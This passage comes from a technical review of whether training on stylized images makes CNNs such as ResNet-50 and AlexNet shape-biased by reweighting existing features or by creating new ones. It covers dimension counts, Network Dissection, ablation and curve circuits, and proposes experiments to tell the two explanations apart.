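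Suppression may also be milder with more realistic pictures. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to tell land birds from water birds in pictures where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. On plain grey backgrounds, its accuracy was at least 93.7% for both types of bird, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background instead.

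Training a new last layer on a small set of images in which the background was uninformative raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 92.9%. The network had started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied some of the bird features, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without starting from those weights. They accept that networks can suppress predictive features in some constructed datasets, but argue that in many practical cases the unused features remain good.

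### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues then applied the same method to texture. They froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and trained new last layers on SIN alone and on SIN together with ImageNet. The table compares these with networks that had every layer trained on the same pictures. "Renditions" are drawings, cartoons and other versions of ImageNet objects. The last column gives accuracy on damaged pictures.

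| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Renditions (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| SIN, last layer only | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| SIN, every layer | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Both, last layer only | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| Both, every layer | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |

Training only a new last layer on SIN adds 12.6 points of shape bias, about a fifth of the 60 points that full training adds. When both image sets are used, it adds 9.2 of 13.3 points, about 70%. Reweighting the final features could therefore explain most of the small rise in the jointly trained network, but most of the large rise in the SIN-trained network requires changes in earlier layers.

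Reweighting existing features improves robustness on ImageNet-C much less than full training does. Training a new last layer on both image sets raises accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for full training. On renditions, however, the new last layer achieves nearly all of the gain from full training.

A fifth is not a strict upper limit on what reweighting can do, because lower layers can also change how much each feature counts by passing some channels on more strongly than others. The last layer of ResNet-50 also comes after pooling, by which point shape is harder to decode. Kirichenko and colleagues chose one of their training settings for its accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful.

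A strong shape bias doesn't necessarily require new filters either, since Li and colleagues produced one in AlexNet and VGG-16 with Top-K, which leaves the filters' weights unchanged. SIN training may work differently, however.

### Counting shape and texture dimensions

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, compared the hidden layers of ImageNet-trained and SIN-trained networks directly. They estimated how many of a layer's dimensions encode shape and how many encode texture, treating each unit as one dimension. Their method has four steps:

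1. Use AdaIN to repaint photographs of single objects, giving each photograph five different textures.
2. Form shape pairs, which show the same photograph in two textures, and texture pairs, which show objects of different categories in the same texture.
3. Pass both pictures of each pair through the network and calculate how strongly each unit's two values correlate across pairs.
4. Add up the correlations over all units, separately for shape and texture pairs, and convert the totals into numbers of dimensions.

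For unit $i$, with values $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for the two pictures in a pair, the correlation is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_i^a,z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z_i^a)\,\text{Var}(z_i^b)}}$$

Suppose a unit has the values 2, 5, 1 and 8 for the first pictures of four shape pairs, and 3, 6, 1 and 7 for the second pictures. The correlation between the two sets of values is 0.96, so the unit responds to something that stays the same when the texture changes. A unit that responded only to texture would have a correlation near zero on shape pairs and a high one on texture pairs.

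The conversion in the last step uses a softmax, which turns scores into shares of a fixed total. If $n$ is the number of units in the layer, the number of dimensions for shape or texture is

$$n_k = n\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}}+e^{s_{\text{texture}}}+e^{s_0}}$$

where $s_k$ is the score for that cue and $s_0$ is a baseline score that depends only on the size of the layer. The remaining dimensions go to a residual category for everything else. Raw totals of correlations could run into the hundreds, and a softmax would then give almost everything to the baseline, so the calculation must rescale them. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on such choices but consider comparisons between networks valid. A count of 349 therefore doesn't mean that someone could point to 349 shape units.

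The table gives their results for the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units, alongside the shape biases that Kirichenko and colleagues measured.

| Network | Shape dimensions | Texture dimensions | Residual | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained | 349 | 692 | 1,007 | 21.4 |
| SIN-trained | 536 | 477 | 1,035 | 81.4 |
| Shape-ResNet | 376 | 640 | 1,032 | 20.5 |

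The counts share a fixed total, so a rise in one can lower the others. Dividing the shape and texture counts by the residual removes this effect. After SIN training, the shape ratio rises from 0.35 to 0.52 and the texture ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.46, so both underlying scores changed.

The SIN-trained network has a shape bias of 81%, but it still has almost as many texture dimensions as shape dimensions. It has 31% fewer texture dimensions than the ImageNet-trained network. The near-even balance doesn't prove that the last layer gives shape extra weight. A network's answer is its highest-scoring category, so a slight advantage for shape in most pictures would be enough to produce a strong shape bias.

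The counts are also a poor guide to differences in shape bias between architectures. Ordinary AlexNet and VGG-16 have similar counts in the layer before the last, with 729 shape and 1,299 texture dimensions in AlexNet and 710 and 1,321 in VGG-16. Yet their shape biases in the original cue-conflict test were 43% and 17%. SIN training changed the counts by similar amounts, to 1,119 shape and 870 texture dimensions in AlexNet and 1,090 and 879 in VGG-16.

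Some of the "shape" dimensions have little to do with extended shape. A BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide has 276 of them, and an untrained ResNet-50 has 268. If the method counts about 270 even in networks that don't encode extended shape, the ImageNet-trained network has roughly 80 more than that baseline and the SIN-trained one roughly 265 more. The relative increase in shape encoding could then be larger than the relative increase in the raw counts.

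Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, studied a much larger set of architectures. They found that networks with more shape units tend to have fewer texture units, which they interpret as competition between the two kinds of feature. Any method that divides a fixed total between shape and texture would produce some of this pattern by itself.

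### Whether stylized pairs favour a SIN-trained network

Islam and colleagues made their pairs with AdaIN, the method used to make SIN. A unit scores highly on shape pairs if its response stays similar when the style changes, so the pairs measure almost the same ability that SIN trains. The new textures came from photographs of patterns and materials instead of paintings, but the process and its distortions were the same. An ImageNet-trained network might have contour detectors that work on photographs but respond erratically to stylized images.

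Another of their experiments lets us check this. They froze each network and trained a small set of extra layers to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object, and a separate set to label each pixel with the object's category. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over categories.

| Network | Object pixels, photographs (%) | Category pixels, photographs (%) | Object pixels, stylized (%) | Category pixels, stylized (%) |
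|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| SIN-trained | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Shape-ResNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

The SIN-trained network does better on stylized images but slightly worse on photographs. It keeps more of its information about where objects are when the surface texture changes, but it doesn't contain more of that information for ordinary pictures.

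The photographs don't isolate shape, because the extra layers can also find an animal by its fur, so part of the ImageNet-trained network's 79.8% may depend on texture. The results don't rule out better contour features in the SIN-trained network, but they show that part of its higher dimension count could come from greater tolerance of stylized images.

Even on stylized images, the SIN-trained network often finds the object but assigns parts of it to the wrong category. For example, it might correctly classify a picture as a bird but label parts of the bird as a dog or a sheep. Islam and colleagues take this as evidence that a shape-biased network doesn't necessarily represent the whole object.

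### Depth and timing

The networks differ mainly in the last two of ResNet-50's five stages. Each cell shows the percentage of dimensions assigned to shape, then the percentage assigned to texture.

| Stage | ImageNet-trained | SIN-trained | Shape-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 / 42.2 | 12.5 / 42.2 | 12.5 / 42.2 |
| 2 | 14.1 / 40.2 | 14.1 / 40.6 | 14.1 / 40.6 |
| 3 | 14.6 / 39.5 | 14.8 / 39.5 | 14.8 / 39.5 |
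| 4 | 15.3 / 37.9 | 17.7 / 34.7 | 17.7 / 34.8 |
| 5 | 17.0 / 33.8 | 26.2 / 23.3 | 18.4 / 31.2 |

Shape-ResNet's dimension counts match those of the SIN-trained network in the fourth stage but are close to those of the ImageNet-trained one in the fifth. Fine-tuning on photographs seems to have reversed most of the change in the fifth stage and left the fourth-stage change in place. That would explain why Shape-ResNet recognises isolated contours better than an ordinary network but still classifies more by texture than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the same combination to the last linear layer, which they think gives texture more weight even when the network has good shape features. The dimension counts suggest that the features feeding that layer changed too.

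In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, the shape share falls from 21.7% after the last convolutional layer to 18.0% in the second fully connected layer, in line with the decline that Hermann and colleagues found by decoding. In the SIN-trained version, it goes from 25.4% to 26.0%. SIN training may therefore help partly by preserving shape information that an ordinary network loses between these layers.

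Starting from ImageNet weights doesn't explain these changes. Islam and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch on ImageNet and on SIN. Both networks began with 268 shape and 872 texture dimensions in the last stage. Training on ImageNet raised the shape count to 363 and lowered the texture count to 667. Training on SIN changed both counts more, to 542 and 457, which are close to those of the released SIN-trained network.

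Networks learn most of their information about object outlines early in training. After 10 of 90 epochs on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had reached 97% of its final score for marking object pixels and 88% of its final score for labelling them by category. Depth matters more for categories than for outlines. With a single extra layer, the fourth stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched the fifth at marking objects, at about 71%, but scored 33.9% for categories, compared with the fifth stage's 50.9%.

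### Comparison with human visual cortex

If SIN training gave a network more human-like shape features, its responses might also become more like those of the human visual system. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared networks with brain scans of people looking at objects such as cats, chairs, faces and scissors. They measured how different the responses to each pair of categories were in each brain region and network layer, then tested whether the categories that produced similar responses in the brain also did so in the network.

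Four ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and three whose training included SIN, matched human visual areas about equally well, though the ImageNet-trained network matched them slightly better in several cases. All four still differed substantially from those areas. SIN training made the network's choices on cue-conflict images more like people's, but did not make its overall organisation of categories more like the brain's.

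This is only weak evidence against new shape features. Two networks can match the brain equally well and still differ from each other. Eight categories give only 28 pairwise differences, and averaging over several pictures of each category hides finer changes. Hermann and Lampinen also found that such comparisons can mostly reflect the easiest feature. When they trained a network to output both an easy and a hard feature, its responses closely resembled those of a network that used only the easy one.

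### How well the evidence supports each hypothesis

There is strong evidence that retraining makes existing shape features count for more, but this explains only part of the effect. Ordinary networks already contain usable shape information, and training only a new last layer raises their shape bias. That bias is still far below the SIN-trained network's 81%, so SIN training must also change the features that reach the last layer.

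Retraining also removes only some of the texture dimensions. In ResNet-50, their number falls by about a third, to 477, which agrees with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training suppresses features that don't predict the label. This count is based on stylized pairs, so it doesn't measure how well the network still distinguishes natural textures such as fur and scales.

It is less certain that retraining creates new shape features. Shape dimensions increase in all three architectures, including in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but the test gives higher scores to networks that are less sensitive to changes of style. There is little evidence of new features for global shape. Doshi and colleagues found that the parts of a picture that most influenced a SIN-trained ResNet-50 were local patches rich in texture, not the whole object.

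A mixture of the three hypotheses fits the results better than any one of them. In the last two stages, responses to contours seem to depend less on surface appearance after retraining, and less shape information is lost before the final decision. Measurements of whole layers can't show whether those responses come from new detectors or from old ones with adjusted inputs.

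## Can the change be traced to particular filters and circuits?

Researchers have partly traced the change to individual units, but the results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues labelled the units of the SIN-trained ResNet-50 by what they detect. They found more texture detectors than in the ImageNet-trained network, even though the SIN-trained network classifies mostly by shape, probably because their method has no label for a plain contour. Removing units and measuring the effect is a more direct test, but the scores they report for it come from AlexNet and its adversarially trained version, so this test doesn't show which units a SIN-trained network uses.

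### How Network Dissection labels a unit

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues treat each unit as a program for marking one concept in pictures and measure how well it does this. Their test pictures come from Broden, a collection with labels for the pixels that belong to each object, texture, colour and so on. The method has four steps:

1. Pass every picture in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation map, which is its response at each position.
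2. Find the threshold that only the strongest 0.5% of the unit's responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For every concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry that concept's label.

The 0.5% cutoff, which *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes, applies to each unit separately, so every unit marks roughly the same total area. The comparison in the last step uses intersection over union, which is the area that both sets of pixels cover divided by the area that either covers:

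$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels that unit $k$ marks in picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set labeled with concept $c$. Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels across the collection, 40,000 pixels are labeled "striped", and 3,000 pixels are in both sets. The two sets together cover 47,000 pixels, so the overlap is 3,000/47,000, or 0.064. If no other concept scores higher, the unit's label is "striped". *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a shorter paper on the same method, counts a unit as a detector for its best concept if the overlap is above 0.04.

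*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best units in their examples overlap with their concepts by only about 30%, and only a small fraction of the units in a ResNet pass 4%.

Overlap scores are low partly because each unit marks only about 0.5% of the total area. If sky fills 5% of that area, a unit that marked nothing but sky would score at most 0.1. A unit that marked pixels at random would score no more than about 0.005 on average, so the 0.04 threshold is well above chance for any single concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the qualitative results. However, a unit that barely passes matches its label only loosely, and another label might fit it almost as well.

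### More texture detectors in the SIN-trained network

Chen and colleagues applied this method to the SIN-trained ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues released. They used about 1,400 concepts in six categories: objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They labelled 3,904 channels, with 64 from the first layer and 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 from the outputs of the four later stages, so more than half came from the last stage.

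The ImageNet-trained network had 127 colour detectors. The SIN-trained network, which had a shape bias of 81.4%, had more colour and texture detectors but fewer object and part detectors. Fine-tuning the SIN-trained network on photographs reversed the shape bias and most of these differences, reducing the number of texture detectors and increasing the number of object and part detectors.

Adversarial training, which also makes networks follow shape, changed the detector counts in the same direction. In AlexNet, colour detectors increased by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. In GoogLeNet, colour detectors increased by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In ResNet-50, about 10% of the units shifted from detecting objects and parts to detecting colours and textures. The increases in colour and texture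 detectors were often larger in the higher layers.

SIN training raised both shape bias and the number of texture units, which contradicts the simple expectation that a network following shape should have fewer texture detectors. Islam and colleagues found a different pattern when they used Network Dissection to compare architectures. They counted 499 texture units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but 592 and 623 in BagNets limited to 33-pixel and 17-pixel patches, which can use less of an object's shape.

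The two groups even disagree about the direction of change in the SIN-trained network, because Islam and colleagues' own method gave it about a third fewer texture dimensions. But the two methods define texture differently. The dimension count treats a unit as encoding texture if it responds the same way to different objects repainted with one texture. Network Dissection counts a unit if its strongest responses in ordinary pictures fall on regions with labels such as "striped". A unit that detects short, dark lines on any surface could therefore count as a texture unit in Network Dissection but not in the dimension count, because it could respond differently to a repainted bird and a repainted bus, whose lines are in different places.

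### Contours without a label

Network Dissection can only label a unit with concepts that Broden contains. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score poorly. Such a unit may still pass the threshold for another concept that often appears in the same places. For a contour detector, that concept is likely to be a texture made of lines.

Published labels for the first layer of an ImageNet-trained network suggest that a texture label can misdescribe what a unit detects. According to MIT CSAIL, 13 of the layer's 96 units match a concept well enough to pass the 0.04 threshold. Six have colour labels, one is labelled "sky", and six have texture labels, five of them "veined" and one "frilly". A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels in each direction, too few to recognise the veins of a leaf or a block of marble. It can detect a thin line or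 an edge, so the "veined" units are probably line or edge detectors.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in the adversarially trained AlexNet, where units labeled "striped" responded to different patterns in different layers. The pictures that most strongly activated these units showed edges in the first layer, vertical bars in the second, and grids and zebras in the fifth. In the standard AlexNet, the "striped" units also responded to curly patterns in the fourth layer and dog faces in the fifth.

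Islam and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind can count units that recognise textures or particular objects but don't identify shape information. Chen and colleagues suggest adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes to the concept set. Some of the extra "texture" units in the SIN-trained network may therefore be contour detectors. Showing them isolated lines and curves would test this, since a unit that needs a repeated pattern should respond only weakly to a single line.

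The number of object detectors may have fallen because many of them depend partly on texture in ordinary networks; missing labels don't explain the drop. A unit that finds dogs by their fur would count as a dog detector, and SIN training would make it less useful. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors than the standard one, but 40 more sky detectors and 12 more ceiling detectors. Broden counts sky and ceilings as objects, but a unit can find them from smooth colour alone.

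The fall in object detectors could also reflect the lower accuracy of both shape-biased ResNet-50s on photographs, which make up most of Network Dissection's test pictures. Networks that recognise fewer objects in photographs might have fewer good object detectors regardless of their shape bias. Fine-tuning doesn't separate these explanations, because it restores accuracy, object detectors and texture preference together. A better comparison would use the networks that Lu and colleagues trained on an infant-vision schedule, one of which reached a shape bias of 70% without losing accuracy. If that network also had fewer object detectors than an ordinary one, low accuracy couldn't be the reason.

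Another possibility is that the additional texture detectors are object detectors that haven't finished forming. An AlexNet trained to classify scenes provides some evidence against this. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports that the network's object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, and that units in the last convolutional layer did not become texture detectors first. That network started from random weights and was trained on different images, so the comparison with SIN training is only suggestive.

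### Removing units one at a time

A unit's label describes where the unit responds, but not how much the network depends on that response. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes this criticism of Network Dissection too. Ablation, which sets a unit's output to zero, measures this dependence directly.

Chen and colleagues ablated one channel at a time and repeated the cue-conflict test each time. A channel's shape score is the number of images that the network had classified by shape but classified differently without the channel. The texture score is the same count for images that the network had classified by texture. The table gives three of their examples, and its last two columns express each score as an approximate share of the network's shape or texture answers. These shares are ranges because Chen and colleagues state only that the networks they tested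 gave shape or texture answers for between 669 and 877 images.

| Unit | Label | Overlap | Shape score | Texture score | Shape answers changed (%) | Texture answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth layer | Spiralled | 0.057 | 18 | 22 | 8–10 | 3–4 |
| AlexNet, fifth layer | Cobwebbed | 0.054 | 3 | 17 | 1–2 | 3 |
| Adversarial AlexNet, fifth layer | Banded | 0.041 | 17 | 19 | 3–4 | 6–8 |

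The "spiralled" unit responds to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Without it, AlexNet no longer recognised some clocks and cars by shape and changed its answers for some images with the textures of cars, birds, chairs or bicycles. The "cobwebbed" unit mainly helps to recognise animals by their fur, as its label suggests. The "banded" unit in the adversarially trained network helps to recognise knives and bottles by both shape and texture.

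On average, AlexNet's texture-labelled units had texture scores nearly twice their shape scores. In the adversarially trained version, the two scores were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's texture units are strongly biased towards texture, while those in the adversarially trained network are general detectors of simple features.

The raw scores don't support that contrast, because the two networks started with different ratios of texture to shape answers. AlexNet gave about 2.8 texture answers for every shape answer, so if removing a unit changed the same share of both, its texture score would be about 2.8 times its shape score. The ratio for AlexNet's texture units is lower, so removing one tends to change a larger share of the shape answers than of the texture answers. The adversarially trained network gave 1.9 shape answers for every texture answer, so equal scores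 mean that a larger share of its texture answers changed.

In both networks, the less common kind of answer was easier to change. The networks may be less certain of those answers, so almost any disturbance would change them. A fair comparison would also ablate units with other labels and test whether texture units affect the two kinds of answer in different proportions than those units do.

Neither score measures a change in shape bias. For example, if AlexNet gives 211 shape answers and 589 texture answers, its shape bias is 26.4%. If ablating the "spiralled" unit turned 18 of the shape answers and 22 of the texture answers into answers that match neither cue, 40 answers would change, but the shape bias would fall by only about one point, to 25.4% (193/760).

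### Removing groups of units

In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed whole groups of units with the same label. They compared AlexNet with its adversarially trained version, removing the same number of units from each and using only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Removing the "dotted" units from the fifth layer of the adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy by about 5 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 9 on noisy ones, 22 on stylized pictures, and 24 on pictures cut into shuffled squares.

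The "dotted" units therefore matter for recognising objects both when their usual arrangement is missing and when their usual texture is missing. Part of the difference from ordinary photographs may again come from lower certainty, since a network is probably closer to making a mistake on altered pictures even when it classifies them correctly. Seven of the ten groups in this layer that mattered most to the adversarially trained network had texture labels.

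In the second layer, the groups of units labelled "perforated" and "striped" mattered most for noisy pictures. Removing either group lowered accuracy by 22 points, compared with an average of 10 for the layer. Chen and colleagues call these units edge detectors, which is further evidence that units with texture labels can detect contours.

Standard AlexNet depended less on any one group of units than the adversarially trained network did. Removing a group from its fifth layer lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.9 points on average, about half the drop in the adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the standard network's units are easier to replace because each responds to more kinds of pattern. At a looser matching threshold of 0.01, a standard AlexNet unit matched 26.1 concepts on average, compared with 22.4 after adversarial training.

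These ablations show that units with texture labels can contribute to shape-based decisions, which makes the texture labels in the SIN-trained ResNet-50 less surprising. However, all the reported scores come from AlexNet and its adversarially trained version, so they don't show how the SIN-trained network makes its decisions. That network may also use its texture units differently, because adversarial training, unlike SIN, leaves the original textures in place.

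### Smoothness of the filters

A filter's weights don't depend on a choice of concepts or test pictures. Chen and colleagues measured the filters' smoothness by total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. A row of weights 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 has a total variation of 1. A filter with lower total variation responds less to changes from one pixel to the next. The table gives the average over each network's convolutional layers.

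| Architecture | Standard training | Adversarial training | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | −42 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | −38 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | +9 |

Chen and colleagues describe adversarially trained filters as smoother on average, but ResNet-50 is an exception. Its first-layer filters became smoother, but its filters became slightly rougher on average across all layers. ResNet-50 also had the largest rise in shape bias of the three architectures, so a network can shift strongly towards shape without its filters becoming smoother overall.

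Total variation also depends on the size of the weights, since doubling every weight in a filter doubles the score. In ResNet-50, a normalisation step after each convolution largely cancels the filter's scale, so the same detector could have a high or a low score. Dividing each filter by the overall magnitude of its weights before comparing networks would remove this dependence on scale.

Chen and colleagues also compared individual first-layer filters, pairing each AlexNet filter with the most highly correlated filter in the adversarially trained network. Many pairs were recognisably the same kind of detector, but the adversarially trained versions were smoother, and their edge detectors were often black and white where AlexNet's were coloured. The adversarially trained network's filters were also less varied overall.

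None of these measurements includes the SIN-trained network. The same comparison would be easy to make, because researchers can read its filters from the published weights. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collects more than a billion 3-by-3 filters from hundreds of trained networks. It treats each filter as a list of nine numbers and compares the distribution of these lists across networks. Using this method to compare the SIN-trained and ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s could show in which layers the mix of filters changed most. The method wouldn't show what the changed filters contribute to a decision, because that depends on which channels they combine.

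### Curve detectors in an ImageNet-trained network

A circuit is a group of units, together with the weights between them, that computes something researchers can describe. The best-understood example in an image classifier detects curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues analysed it in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), using InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The network had learned only from ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no stylized images.

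The researchers studied ten units in one of the network's middle layers. Each responds most strongly to a curve facing one direction and less strongly as the curve turns away from it. Together, the units cover all directions. To check that the units respond to curves themselves, the researchers examined photographs that activated them to different degrees and drew artificial curves that varied in direction and tightness.

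The circuit builds these detectors in stages, starting with first-layer filters that respond to small edges at particular angles. Later units combine edges into lines and then into rough, short curves, which the ten curve detectors combine into longer, more precise ones. A curve detector has positive weights for lines and short curves that lie along its preferred curve, so the angle must match the curve at each position. For example, a detector for an upward arch has positive weights for a rising line on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right. Curve detectors also have negative weights for curves that bend the opposite way. Rotating this pattern gives roughly the weights of the next curve detector.

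Cammarata and colleagues then built an artificial version of the circuit, setting its weights by hand according to these rules. Its units responded to curves much as the learned ones do, which is strong evidence that they had understood the circuit.

GoogLeNet mostly classifies cue-conflict images by texture, but it also contains a circuit that detects contours precisely, so such networks can't be learning only texture. The circuit is compatible with the weaker claim that they usually classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Network Dissection would probably have missed what the circuit does, because Broden has no concept for a plain curve and the nearest label might be a texture such as "spiralled".

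A curve detector covers only a small part of most objects, so it provides information about local shape. Later units might also combine many small curves to detect textures such as scales or curly hair. To learn whether a network uses curves to recognise shape, researchers therefore have to trace the weights leading out of the curve detectors as well as those leading into them.

Some later units in the same network encode the arrangement of parts. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes a car detector with positive weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, and negative weights for the reverse. Counting parts regardless of position would not require this pattern. The arrangement spans only part of the image and may matter little when texture indicates another category, but it shows that training on photographs can produce circuits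 that detect more than short contours.

These circuits suggest how SIN training might work without new detectors. If the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has similar curve units, SIN training could leave their incoming weights almost unchanged and strengthen the weights that connect them to object categories. Islam and colleagues found that dimension counts change mainly in the last two stages, which fits this account because early contour detectors could stay the same while later units use them differently. The finding would also fit if training built new object detectors from the existing curve units, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

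### Features spread over several units

Units may be the wrong parts to compare, because one unit can respond to both dog faces and stripes, and a network can represent one feature with a combination of many units. Sparse autoencoders are a recent way to deal with this. These small networks learn to reconstruct a layer's activations using many more features than the layer has units, but only a few features can be active for any one picture. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing.

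*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary pretrained vision networks, using the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. Its tests included 50,000 sketches to compare reliance on shape and texture. But the autoencoders received only the class token, which summarises the whole image, so they couldn't be used to trace a contour from one position to another.

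A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that applies sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis to a SIN-trained network, but one may exist. A natural approach would be to train one autoencoder on the combined activations of the ImageNet-trained and SIN-trained networks. Features active in both networks could be old features with a new influence, and features active only in the SIN-trained network could be new. Researchers would still have to remove these features to learn whether they affect the network's answers.

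### An experiment that could distinguish old units from new ones

A decisive experiment would match units between the two kinds of network, predict which of them produce the shape bias, and then remove or swap them. It would need several training runs because cue-conflict scores may vary with the random starting weights. In Ritter and colleagues' test, scores varied across starting weights with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If cue-conflict scores varied as much, the difference between the averages of two groups of five networks would have a standard error of about 3 points, so an effect of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance.

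For each set of random starting weights, the researchers would train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on SIN for the same number of steps. They would also repeat the original procedure, which starts SIN training from ImageNet weights, and compare it with the same amount of additional training on photographs. These comparisons would separate the effects of stylized pictures from those of the starting weights and longer training.

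To match units across networks, researchers need to show every network the same photographs and stylized images and record how each unit responds at each position. Two units match if their responses are highly correlated. Comparing weights, as Chen and colleagues did in the first layer, doesn't work directly in deeper layers, because the same channels can come in a different order in each network. A unit that appears in most SIN-trained networks but has no close match in any ImageNet-trained one might be a new detector. The researchers should also check whether a combination of units in the ImageNet-trained networks reproduces its responses, since the feature might already have existed there, spread across several units.

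They could then make four tests, for which the two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If existing units count for more | If new units produce the change |
|---|---|---|
| Match contour units | Nearly all have matches in ImageNet-trained networks | Some appear only in SIN-trained networks |
| Train only one multiplier per channel on SIN | Shape bias approaches 81% | Shape bias rises much less |
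| Ablate the unmatched contour units in a SIN-trained network | Shape bias changes little | Shape bias falls substantially |
| Put SIN-trained units into an ImageNet-trained network, at their original strength | Shape bias changes little | Shape bias rises |

The second test keeps the filters fixed and trains only the multipliers that set how strongly each channel passes on its output. This can still change what a unit detects, because it changes the relative strength of the unit's inputs. Matching the units again after training would show how often this happens. Restricting the multipliers to the last two stages, where Islam and colleagues found most of the change, would reduce the problem.

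The fourth test would run both networks on the same picture and replace the outputs of selected units in the ImageNet-trained network with those of units from the SIN-trained one. The later layers were trained on the original units' outputs, so the researchers might need a small set of weights to translate between the networks. Those weights could also change how much the network relies on shape. The same exchange between two ImageNet-trained networks would show how large this side effect is.

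The loss of texture units needs a separate test. Researchers could remove the texture units in the ImageNet-trained network that have no match in the SIN-trained one. If shape bias then rose to near 81%, losing those units would be enough to explain the behaviour. In every test, researchers should report shape and texture answers separately. They could also remove randomly chosen units that are equally active, to measure how much of each effect comes from damaging the network in general.

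Researchers should choose the units with one set of images and test their predictions on another, including silhouettes and visual anagrams. If removing the new contour units lowered shape bias but left performance on anagrams unchanged, those units would account for the network's shape preference on cue-conflict images through local contours, without improving its grasp of how the parts of an object fit together.
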